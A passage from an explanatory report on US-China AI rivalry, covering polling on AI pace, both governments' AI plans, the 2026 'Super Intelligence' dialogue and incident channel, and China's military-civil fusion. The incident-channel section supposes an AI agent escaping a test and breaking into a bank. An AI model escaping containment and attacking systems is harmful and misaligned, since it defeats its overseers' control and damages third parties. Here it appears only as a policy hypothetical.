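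The question also mentions no trade-offs, so respondents can call leadership important without giving anything up. Meanwhile, enthusiasm for the technology is falling. In Public First's 2025 poll, 40% of Americans thought AI would make society better and 36% thought it would make it worse. In 2026, 31% said better and 40% said worse. Among those aged 18 to 24, "better" went from 4 points ahead to 13 points behind "worse", according to Dahlkamp. This age group also cares least about leading.

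### Polls on speed and safety

When pollsters ask Americans about the pace of AI without mentioning a rival, most want it slower. In May 2026, 71% told The Economist and YouGov that AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Economist, a news magazine, had no obvious stake in the answer, but many of the more detailed polls come from organisations that have one.

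The best-known survey was published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. The non-profit campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and that month it launched a public statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The firm it hired interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. 64% said either that nobody should ever develop superintelligence, which the questionnaire called "superhuman AI", or that developers should first confirm that they can control it.

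Before answering, respondents read a description of the technology, which said that supporters see "enormous benefits" and critics see "extreme risks". It also said that many AI researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks. Many researchers do expect this, but the description didn't mention those who disagree. Reading it would give a person more reason to want a pause.

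The format also made agreement easy, because respondents judged each approach separately and could support more than one. At least a third of the sample must have backed both slow development and an immediate pause. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group, so at least a few must have supported both. Although the survey is good evidence that people dislike the current approach, it is weak evidence about which alternative they would choose if they could have only one.

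In a less often quoted result from the same survey, about 60% said that competing with other countries is a good reason to develop expert-level AI. This ranked sixth of the seven benefits listed, far behind curing diseases at 83%. For superhuman AI the share was 59%, but it ranked third of six, ahead of ending disease and ageing. The survey, funded by a group opposed to speed, therefore found that most respondents accepted the main argument for speed and that most also supported a pause.

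The AI Policy Institute, which commissions and publishes polls on AI policy, did more than most to test its own wording. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. The survey asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, five as a choice between options and three as a policy to support or oppose. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, and was lowest for testing the most capable models for national security risks. A majority supported oversight in every version, but the 19-point gap comes from the question, so an advocate could honestly quote either figure. Support for banning a data centre also fell by 19 points when voters could choose to allow it with compulsory safeguards.

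Mentioning China may matter more than any of this. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argued on television in June that an "FDA for AI", which would require approval before release as for new drugs, could make America lose the race. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals was the second most popular approach in the Future of Life Institute's survey. In 2025, Public First found Americans in both parties torn over whether slowing AI would be worth it if that let China take the lead. In its 2026 poll, by contrast, majorities in nearly every country clearly supported a pause in AI development.

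Part of that difference may be a real change in mood, since American optimism fell so much in the year between. It may also depend on what kind of pause people have in mind. Someone could consistently support a pause that applies to every country, which would leave the order of the race unchanged, but oppose one that applies only to American companies, which would give a rival time to catch up.

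## How the American and Chinese governments describe the competition

The Chinese government's AI plans include dates and numerical targets, and since 2025 the most prominent targets have been for how widely people and firms in China use AI. The American government includes fewer numbers in its plans and talks more openly about beating a rival. No national plan in either country sets a target for building AGI, although companies in both say they are trying to build it.

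### China's plans

Foreign commentators who want to show that China means to dominate AI usually quote the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council published in July 2017. The plan calls AI a new focus of international competition and sets three deadlines.

| Deadline | China's intended standing | Core AI industry | AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
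| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and a (or the) main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The last row is uncertain because Chinese has no articles and the adjective *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major". The goal for 2030 could therefore be to become "the world's primary AI innovation centre" or "a major" one. English translations usually use the stronger version. That reading is reasonable because the same sentence also sets the goal of world-leading theory, technology and applications, but China could meet the goal as worded without being ahead of every other country.

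The money targets are easier to check. China's industry ministry put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which already exceeds the target for 2030. American companies still had the best models that year, so a country can meet the target without leading in AI. Officials also decide which companies count as "core", which makes the target easier to meet.

The State Council gave most of the work to companies. They were to choose the technical approaches and the products, while the state provided planning, money, rules and security. Within months, the science ministry had picked four companies to run national AI platforms in fields where they already worked: Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

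One of the plan's six main tasks is about defence. The State Council wanted research institutes, universities, companies and military units to coordinate regularly and share resources, and AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment. The task is part of the wider policy of military-civil fusion. The passage describing it is short and names no company or budget, so finding out what happened in practice requires looking at contracts.

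By 2025 the Chinese government's emphasis had moved from inventing AI to using it. That August the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a policy of adding AI to the rest of the economy. According to a consensus document from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), an American non-profit that organises talks between the two countries, the opinions contain six "key actions" and eight support measures. The actions cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The support measures include better models, data and computing power.

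The main target of AI Plus is for the use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council did not explain how to calculate these figures. If phones with built-in AI assistants count, China could get most of the way to 90% as people replace their old phones, but the target would be far harder to reach if it counts only factories or hospitals that have changed how they work.

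The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. In its October 2025 proposals for the plan, the Party's Central Committee called for full implementation of AI Plus and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. The language is competitive, but the goal is to use AI in factories and services. The Central Committee also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software, because an economy that depends on AI would otherwise depend on foreign suppliers for them.

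China's international proposals emphasize access to AI. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed forming exclusive groups to stop other countries from developing AI, an obvious reference to American limits on chip exports. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, at Shanghai's annual AI conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These proposals would give poorer countries more say in the rules and would also bring Chinese companies customers.

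### American plans

The American government described AI as a contest with China well before ChatGPT existed. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. It focused mainly on the armed forces, intelligence agencies and the industries that support them. It recommended that the armed forces be "AI-ready" by 2025, that federal spending on non-defence AI research reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and that American chipmaking stay at least two generations ahead of China's. It wanted the government to lead the effort through a White House council under the vice-president.

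The Trump administration continued to treat China as the rival but changed how the United States would compete. A January 2025 executive order made it policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety. On 23 July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. According to its opening lines, whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem" will set global AI standards and reap the economic and military benefits. By this definition, a country wins when more people build on its technology than on any other country's.

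The action plan contains more than 90 proposed actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure and international policy, but almost no numerical targets. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said informally that the measure of success is market share, meaning how much of the world runs on American chips and models. This explains why the administration supports American open-weight models, and why it followed the plan with an order to promote exports of complete packages of chips, software and models. A Brazilian hospital or an Indonesian ministry that installs one of these packages will probably not install a Chinese one.

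Private companies do nearly all the work in this strategy. The government's part is to speed up permits for data centres, remove regulations, buy AI for its own use and keep the best chips from rivals. In a further order, issued in December 2025, Trump justified action against state AI laws by citing a race "with adversaries for supremacy". He used competition with China as a reason to restrict companies less, whereas the 2021 commission had used it to argue for a larger government role.

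The official strategies of 2025 are more alike than their titles suggest. Both governments want their own companies' AI in general use at home and abroad, and both treat chips as the weak point to protect or attack. They differ most over international rules. The American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and three days after its publication Li Qiang proposed creating a new international body.

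### Whether China is racing to AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb, so that the United States would build AGI first. The comparison assumes that China is also racing to build AGI, when it may be pursuing something else.

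In *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, an interview for *Time*, Campbell (2026) contrasted an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI with a Chinese policy of spreading AI through society, and Baidu's chief executive agreed. Li said the American mainstream wants to invest hugely in AGI to be ahead of China and everyone else, whereas "we care more about applications". China has many factories that must make things cheaply and efficiently, and Li wants AI to solve their problems.

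Li also said he was "not even convinced that there is so-called AGI", meaning one model that suits every purpose and is better than anyone at everything. He argued that ability is not enough, since even Einstein could not solve a problem he didn't know existed, and that a company close to its customers knows what needs solving. Baidu therefore trains its Ernie models for particular uses, such as search and the artificial presenters that sell goods on livestreams, and accepts that other models will be better elsewhere.

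This objection to AGI is weaker than it sounds, because AGI in the usual sense doesn't have to beat every specialist or specialised model. Even if Li is right that no model will be the best at everything, a single model could still do most office work. The Einstein argument is also somewhat weaker if a model can get information from a factory's records and engineers, as a newly hired consultant would.

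Li also has commercial reasons for his view. He told Campbell that Chinese firms probably cannot match what Google and OpenAI invest in training models, and that Chinese AI chips are probably two or three generations behind. The head of such a company benefits if customers and investors believe that models matter less than what people do with them. But Li says he was already telling people to focus on applications in 2023, when nearly everyone was asking about Ernie.

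His description of the United States is less accurate. In *Time*'s edited text, Li says that "the state invests hugely" to reach AGI. The transcript of the accompanying video has "they invest", which is closer to the truth, because American companies have paid for nearly all of the effort to build AGI. Four of the largest spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. Eleven days after the Baidu conference where Li gave the interview, Trump did launch a federal AI program, the Genesis Mission, which he called comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to use AI and the government's laboratories to speed up scientific research, which Li would presumably call an application.

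Other Chinese executives contradict Li about their own companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025, when Alibaba announced at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) of spending on AI and cloud computing over three years. That September he described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. In January 2026 leading researchers from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent met in Beijing at a conference called AGI-Next. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, was clearly describing a race when he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less.

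The evidence about officials is harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover any chatbot. The Politburo could have meant either, since ChatGPT had been released five months earlier. A month later, the city of Beijing used the same term in the title of measures to help AI companies with computing power and data.

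Zhu Songchun left a professorship in Los Angeles in 2020 to found the government-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023, as a member of China's national political advisory body, he proposed that the country treat AGI the way it had treated "two bombs, one satellite", its programme of the 1950s and 1960s to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. His proposal was very close to a Chinese Manhattan Project. But the advisory body has no power to adopt such a proposal, and the central government's later plans do not resemble it. When Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he stressed self-reliance and practical applications.

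The usual argument therefore compares two different kinds of thing, the ambitions of American companies and the published plans of the Chinese government. Each country has several companies trying to build AGI, and the American ones have far more money and chips. Both governments mostly promote the adoption of AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are racing to AGI, but nothing in China's published plans shows that the state is.

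A state programme could be secret, as the original Manhattan Project was. It would need a great many advanced chips, which China is short of, and would compete for them with the companies that AI Plus depends on. The clearest sign of such a programme would be officials moving chips from ordinary businesses to a single laboratory. The two strategies could also merge without anyone deciding that they should. A model that could run a factory's planning, purchasing and repairs would need many of the abilities that people expect of AGI, and the fees the factory paid would help fund the next model.

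### The talks of 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI under President Biden, with results that Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes as modest. They agreed in November 2023 to hold talks, and officials met in Geneva six months later. The meeting produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although the Americans called it "candid and constructive" and the Chinese described it slightly more warmly. In November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

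*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and found that both sides also worried about unreliable systems and about algorithms that nobody can inspect. These shared worries make talks possible, but they don't show whether either side would slow down or let the other check that it had.

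Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters* (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2026) reported that on May 19, after Trump's visit to Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the countries would start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. In July, Reuters reported that the first session would be in September. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and pointed to China's 28 new partnerships. Those partnerships can't be why Washington originally wanted talks, because the governments had agreed on the dialogue two months before China announced them.

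The first session took place in New York in September, during a round of trade negotiations. Two economic officials, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, led the session, according to China's state broadcaster, CCTV (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls it the first AI dialogue "under" the trade mechanism, which is how China can describe it as a first despite the earlier talks in Geneva.

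Xi then made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. According to the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), Xi told Trump that two major AI powers should each develop their strengths and not guard against each other, that they should jointly prevent misuse, and that people must keep control of the technology. In the same account, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. In public, however, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.

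Each government published its own list of results. The White House's list is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items.

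| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Change of term | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |

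The two passages match so closely, sentence by sentence, that officials must have worked from a common text and then each used their own government's word. Only the White House says that both leaders agreed to the new word. News organisations often reported the change as a joint decision, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) did in its summary. Xi may have agreed in conversation, but his foreign ministry left the change out of its list and used "AI" throughout.

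Trump objects to the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He wants all US government documents to use "super intelligence" instead, which he considers "much more accurate". The new term confuses people reading the agreement, because researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond the best humans, while the White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including the chatbots and image generators of 2026. The Super Intelligence Dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and its name is not evidence that either government expects machines beyond human ability soon, or that the two have begun to negotiate about them.

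The incident channel could matter more than the name. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Neither government has said what would count as an incident, although the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American bank, a quick warning could persuade Washington that this was an accident and not an attack. But the Chinese government would first have to learn of the break-in from the company, and then admit to a rival that one of its best laboratories had lost control of a system. Officials would need to settle how the channel would work before an emergency,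 but on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

Both sides also explained how little they had conceded. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He was guarding against rules that might bind the United States. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness between the countries means rejecting a zero-sum game and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Wang was guarding against a lead that China could not close. He was speaking about relations in general, but a policy of American AI dominance would clearly fail his test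 of fairness.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent said the purpose of the dialogue was to share methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", which is very close to what Xi had said in Washington. Officials of the two countries can evidently agree on that wording, but they disagree about whether it calls for international rules.

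That disagreement was public by 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The tone was otherwise friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls.

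Trump and Xi discussed AI at their November meeting in Shenzhen, but there is no clear evidence of a working session like the one in New York, with officials comparing test methods. IANS had suggested in September that the promised "next exchange" probably referred to the leaders' own meeting, in which case the exchange took place. Bessent had said only that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and two days beforehand EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

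BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish such guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. This is possible, since Trump could reject worldwide regulation and still accept a few limits agreed with Xi alone. But BigGo is a news aggregator, and its report alone is not enough evidence for an agreement of that importance.

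### How other countries describe their place

Governments elsewhere have to decide whether to compete in AI, buy it from others or set rules for it. The European Union says it is still competing. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment.

Britain has moved towards seeking common rules for all countries. At that same summit it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed. Britain said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. On 30 November 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement that his office titled *We need to draw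 a line in the sand*. He wants a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Xi has already endorsed the principle of human control, and Bessent has come close to endorsing it. But Burnham intends to pursue the compact through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that the United States has asked not to govern AI.

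## How China's military-civil fusion works

In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council asked companies, universities and military units to share resources. The request continued a policy dating from the late 1970s, when Chinese leaders began trying to connect the country's arms industry with the rest of its economy. Their main aim was at first to help the economy and later to help the armed forces.

### From Deng to Xi

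In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*), which encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes the policy's aims as boosting the civilian economy and making the arms industry more efficient. Private companies contributed little to defence over the next three decades. Most lacked the money or skills, and some senior officers preferred the state firms they knew, occasionally because those firms paid them.

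Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*) in his report to the 2007 Party Congress. According to CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, fusion requires closer coordination than integration and gives civilian and military development more equal weight. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and the Party added it to its charter in 2017.

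Xi's stated goal is an "integrated national strategic system", in which the government can draw on civilian, security and military resources as a single pool. *National Strategic Integration* (Cheung, 2023) explains that this is more a process than a structure, despite the word "system". In a March 2023 speech to military delegates, Xi listed priorities including technological self-reliance, stronger defence supply chains and larger strategic reserves. The goal therefore covers far more than AI or private companies. Two years later, *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025) still described the effort as opaque and in its infancy.

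### Why officials stopped using the term

Xi appears to have last used the phrase "military-civil fusion" in public in 2019. The five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 don't contain it, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in the magazine *The Diplomat*. The article attributes the phrase's disappearance to American criticism, which put Chinese companies and laboratories at risk of losing money and partners. Cheung agrees and dates the censorship of the term to 2019, but McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear.

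The policy itself continued. The 2021 plan still called for closer military-civil collaboration in AI and quantum technology, and the Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* identifies a section of the 2026 plan that deals with fusion in substance, including how the armed forces should submit their requirements to civilian planners. The Party charter still lists fusion among its strategies, and provincial fusion commissions still operate in Shandong and Hainan. In Qingdao, a laboratory founded in 2016 by a civilian institute and the navy's submarine academy removed "military-civil fusion" from its name but kept fitting underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for finding submarines.

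*China's Military-Civil Defusion* (The Wire China, 2024) found that listed firms, too, had begun to obscure the name of a large state fund that invests in dual-use technology.

Xi first used the phrase "national strategic integration" in 2017, while "fusion" was still in common use, at a meeting of the commission that runs fusion. Cheung calls integration the successor to fusion, but the same commission now oversees it. The main Chinese official media mentioned the new phrase fewer than 20 times a year until 2022, then 127 times in the first nine months of 2023. For a company deciding whether to sell to the PLA, the change of name probably matters much less than the licences and contracts, which stayed in place.

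### The channels between companies and the PLA

Fusion reaches companies through several separate channels, and a company has much more freedom to refuse in some than in others.

| Channel | What the state provides | What the firm provides | Can the firm refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central commission | Priorities, and coordination of ministries, provinces and the PLA | Nothing directly | It receives no direct request |
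| Procurement and licences | Contracts and permission to compete for them | Products, and access for inspectors | Yes, by not applying |
| Investment funds | Capital | Shares, and often work on dual-use products | Yes, before it takes the money |
| Joint laboratories and contests | Military problems, partners and sometimes funding | Engineers and methods | Usually |
| "National AI team" | Status and a field to lead | Tools that other firms can use | Probably, at some political cost |
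| Party committees | Contact with officials, sometimes easier finance | A place for the Party inside the firm | It must accept the committee, but not always its advice |
| Security laws | Orders backed by penalties | Data, access or technical help | Not openly |

The Party set up the Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development in 2017, with Xi as its head, because ministries, local governments and the armed forces had conflicting priorities. Provinces and some cities created their own versions. It's hard to tell from outside how far the commission has fixed the problem. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to the commission that advises the US Congress on China, Kania (2023) noted that once leaders declare fusion a priority, officials relabel their existing work as fusion. A long list of fusion projects is therefore poor evidence of how much technology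 moves between civilian and military organizations.

Procurement reform affects firms more directly. The PLA opened a website for equipment tenders in 2015 and later cut the number of certificates weapons suppliers need from four to three. In 2017 it created a "rapid response" unit in Shenzhen to find commercial technology, probably modeled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Companies have good reasons to bid. McFaul and colleagues point out that a public contract can lead to invitation-only ones, which often have higher profit margins, and that registered suppliers also get subsidies and a better reputation.

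Few private Chinese companies did defence work by the end of the 2010s. About 1,000 private firms held the certificate for weapons research and production in 2016, and about 2,300 held a similar certificate for equipment makers in 2018. Chinese experts estimated that 2% of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, up from less than 1% in 2010. The share has probably risen since. But Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, warn that many supposedly private suppliers are subsidiaries of state conglomerates, so the real increase may be smaller than the counts suggest.

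State investment funds offer capital to firms that may be years away from a military contract. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief for the Washington think tank CNAS, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai counted more than 35 fusion funds founded since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. They doubted the total because some funds seem not to spend what they raise, some may claim more than they have raised, and others may send the money back to state arms makers. Even so, a young company can find it hard to turn down such money when private investors are scarce, and taking it gives the company a shareholder with military interests.

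Joint laboratories bring company engineers and military researchers together to work on the same problem. In 2016 the PLA's Naval Engineering University founded one with two cable makers and a civilian university to work on undersea optical networks. Contests require less commitment. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has sponsored a contest in recognising objects in images, which is useful for automated targeting. A firm can enter for the publicity and never sell the PLA anything, so taking part shows interest and perhaps ability, but not a continuing relationship.

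### The national AI team

In 2017 the science ministry picked Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to run AI platforms, making them the first members of the "national AI team". It added the facial-recognition company SenseTime in 2018 and ten more firms in 2019, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Each member is supposed to build a platform of tools and data that smaller companies can use, so the ministry doesn't have to build one itself.

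Kania and Laskai found the members' obligations somewhat ambiguous, although the word "team" suggests a chain of command. The fields that members lead are mostly civilian, such as medical imaging. The PLA can use members' open tools, as anyone can, and it can use American companies' open tools too. Membership shows that the ministry considers a company important and expects it to help. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (Uber), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, treats the team as one sign that the Party increasingly relies on private companies for innovation. That reliance gives the companies some bargaining power, at least while nobody else can do the work as well.

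### Party committees and security laws

The Party's charter requires a Party branch in any organisation with at least three Party members, including private companies, and company law requires the firm to accommodate it. In a large technology company, the branch may be a committee that includes senior managers. The Party can use it to gather information and make its wishes known. Kania and Laskai cite corporate governance research which found that even some state-owned enterprises did not follow Party orders, and that those that did often complied only symbolically. Among private companies, the best predictor of compliance was whether board members or the chief executive had political connections. It is also hard to know whether the committee made any difference when a firm does military work willingly.

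The security laws are the strongest evidence for the view that no Chinese firm can refuse to help the state. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence agencies "in accordance with [the] law", in the English version heard by a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). A later provision lets the agencies require any organisation or citizen to give "necessary" help, according to a summary by China Justice Observer. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) calls the duties created by the law ill-defined and open-ended.

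The law counts military intelligence bodies as intelligence agencies, but not ordinary PLA purchasing offices. It would easily cover a demand for a company's recordings of foreign customers. An order to spend two years building software for an artillery brigade would be harder to justify under it, though the wording is loose enough that a company could hardly count on winning in a Chinese court. The state has clearer powers in wartime, when the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets it requisition civilian property and facilities, with compensation, and obliges owners to hand them over.

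China has no law that makes companies take part in military-civil fusion. Its legislature began considering one in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but had not published it as of January 2026, according to Liao and Arostegui. Chinese specialists complain about this gap, partly because companies want to know who will own inventions they develop with the military.

### How a product would reach a PLA unit

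A hypothetical company in Chengdu sells software that transcribes customer-service calls, and a PLA signals unit wants to do the same with radio traffic. Real Chinese suppliers face the obstacles described here.

The company first has to learn that the unit wants the software. It can find a published tender online, but if the requirement is considered secret, the unit may approach only suppliers it already knows, and a newcomer would not hear of it.

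Next the company needs permission to bid. Kania and Laskai found that firms with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the necessary licences. If a Hong Kong fund owns 8% of the Chengdu company, somebody has to buy the fund out or persuade officials to make an exception. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 went further by moving its listing from an American stock exchange to China, apparently to prove its loyalty. The Chengdu company would also need a secrecy clearance, because its software would process military communications. It might reasonably decide to sell to a bank instead, since a bank would pay sooner and require less.

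If the Chengdu company does bid, it may be competing with a subsidiary of CETC, the state-owned military electronics maker, which can offer the radios and the transcription together. Ten state conglomerates dominate the arms industry, and their executives hold ranks equivalent to vice-minister, which gives them influence over the officials who buy from them. *Modernizing a giant* (Dupont-Sinhsattanak, 2025), a study of the accounts of listed Chinese companies, found that private firms do enter the industry, but as suppliers to the conglomerates. The Chengdu company's most likely way into the PLA is therefore to sell its software to CETC. CETC would then control the relationship with the unit, and because intellectual property is weakly protected, it might learn enough to replace the software with its own.

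Corruption can distort bidding for military contracts, for example when an official writes the specification to suit a friend. Anti-corruption purges can also block legitimate purchases, because officers have less reason to approve an unusual purchase while investigators are examining their department. Between 2023 and 2024 the authorities removed senior generals from the PLA's main equipment department and the Rocket Force, along with executives of state arms makers. They also removed the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had previously run the equipment department.

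A contract would bring a technical problem, because the software was trained on telephone calls, in which people mostly speak in full sentences over a clear line. Soldiers on a radio use code words and clipped phrases, often in regional accents and over heavy noise. To adapt the software, engineers would need many hours of accurately transcribed recordings of this speech. The unit may have recordings but no transcripts, or may refuse to let the recordings leave its network. Chinese planners seem to know that military data is a weakness, since the 2026 five-year plan listed developing data resources among its goals for building advanced combat forces.

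The PLA posts military representatives to suppliers to supervise contracts and check that the software works. By 2022, about 80% of them were civilians on contract, according to Liao and Arostegui, and state media have complained that many need retraining in military matters. The PLA normally allows two years for an ordinary development project and three for an important one. That schedule is reasonable for a radio, but commercial speech recognition could improve so much in two years that the software delivered to a unit would be worse than what its soldiers have on their own phones.

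The unit could also avoid most of this by downloading an open-weight speech model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, whose weights have been public since 2022. No Chinese company would have to apply for a licence, and OpenAI could not refuse to supply the model. The PLA has used DeepSeek's open models in its network of military hospitals, according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that favours tougher measures against China. The unit would still need good recordings and people who could adapt the model.

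### Whether fusion is a fact or an aspiration

Many American officials describe fusion as already achieved. In October 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China must share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told Silicon Valley executives much the same three months later. If they were right, the PLA could have whatever a Chinese AI company made, and the important question about the company would be how good its technology is. The *Diplomat* article from 2026 still describes fusion as a requirement on companies, research organisations and individuals.

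Kania and Laskai think this view treats a goal as if China had already achieved it. They argue that Xi gives fusion so much attention because earlier attempts failed, and that the Chinese government has relied much more on incentives than on force. They also think the American officials misread the law. The investor Peter Thiel similarly said that an amendment to China's constitution required all research to be shared with the PLA, but he seems to have meant the 2017 change to the Party's charter, which binds only Party members and merely names fusion in a list of strategies.

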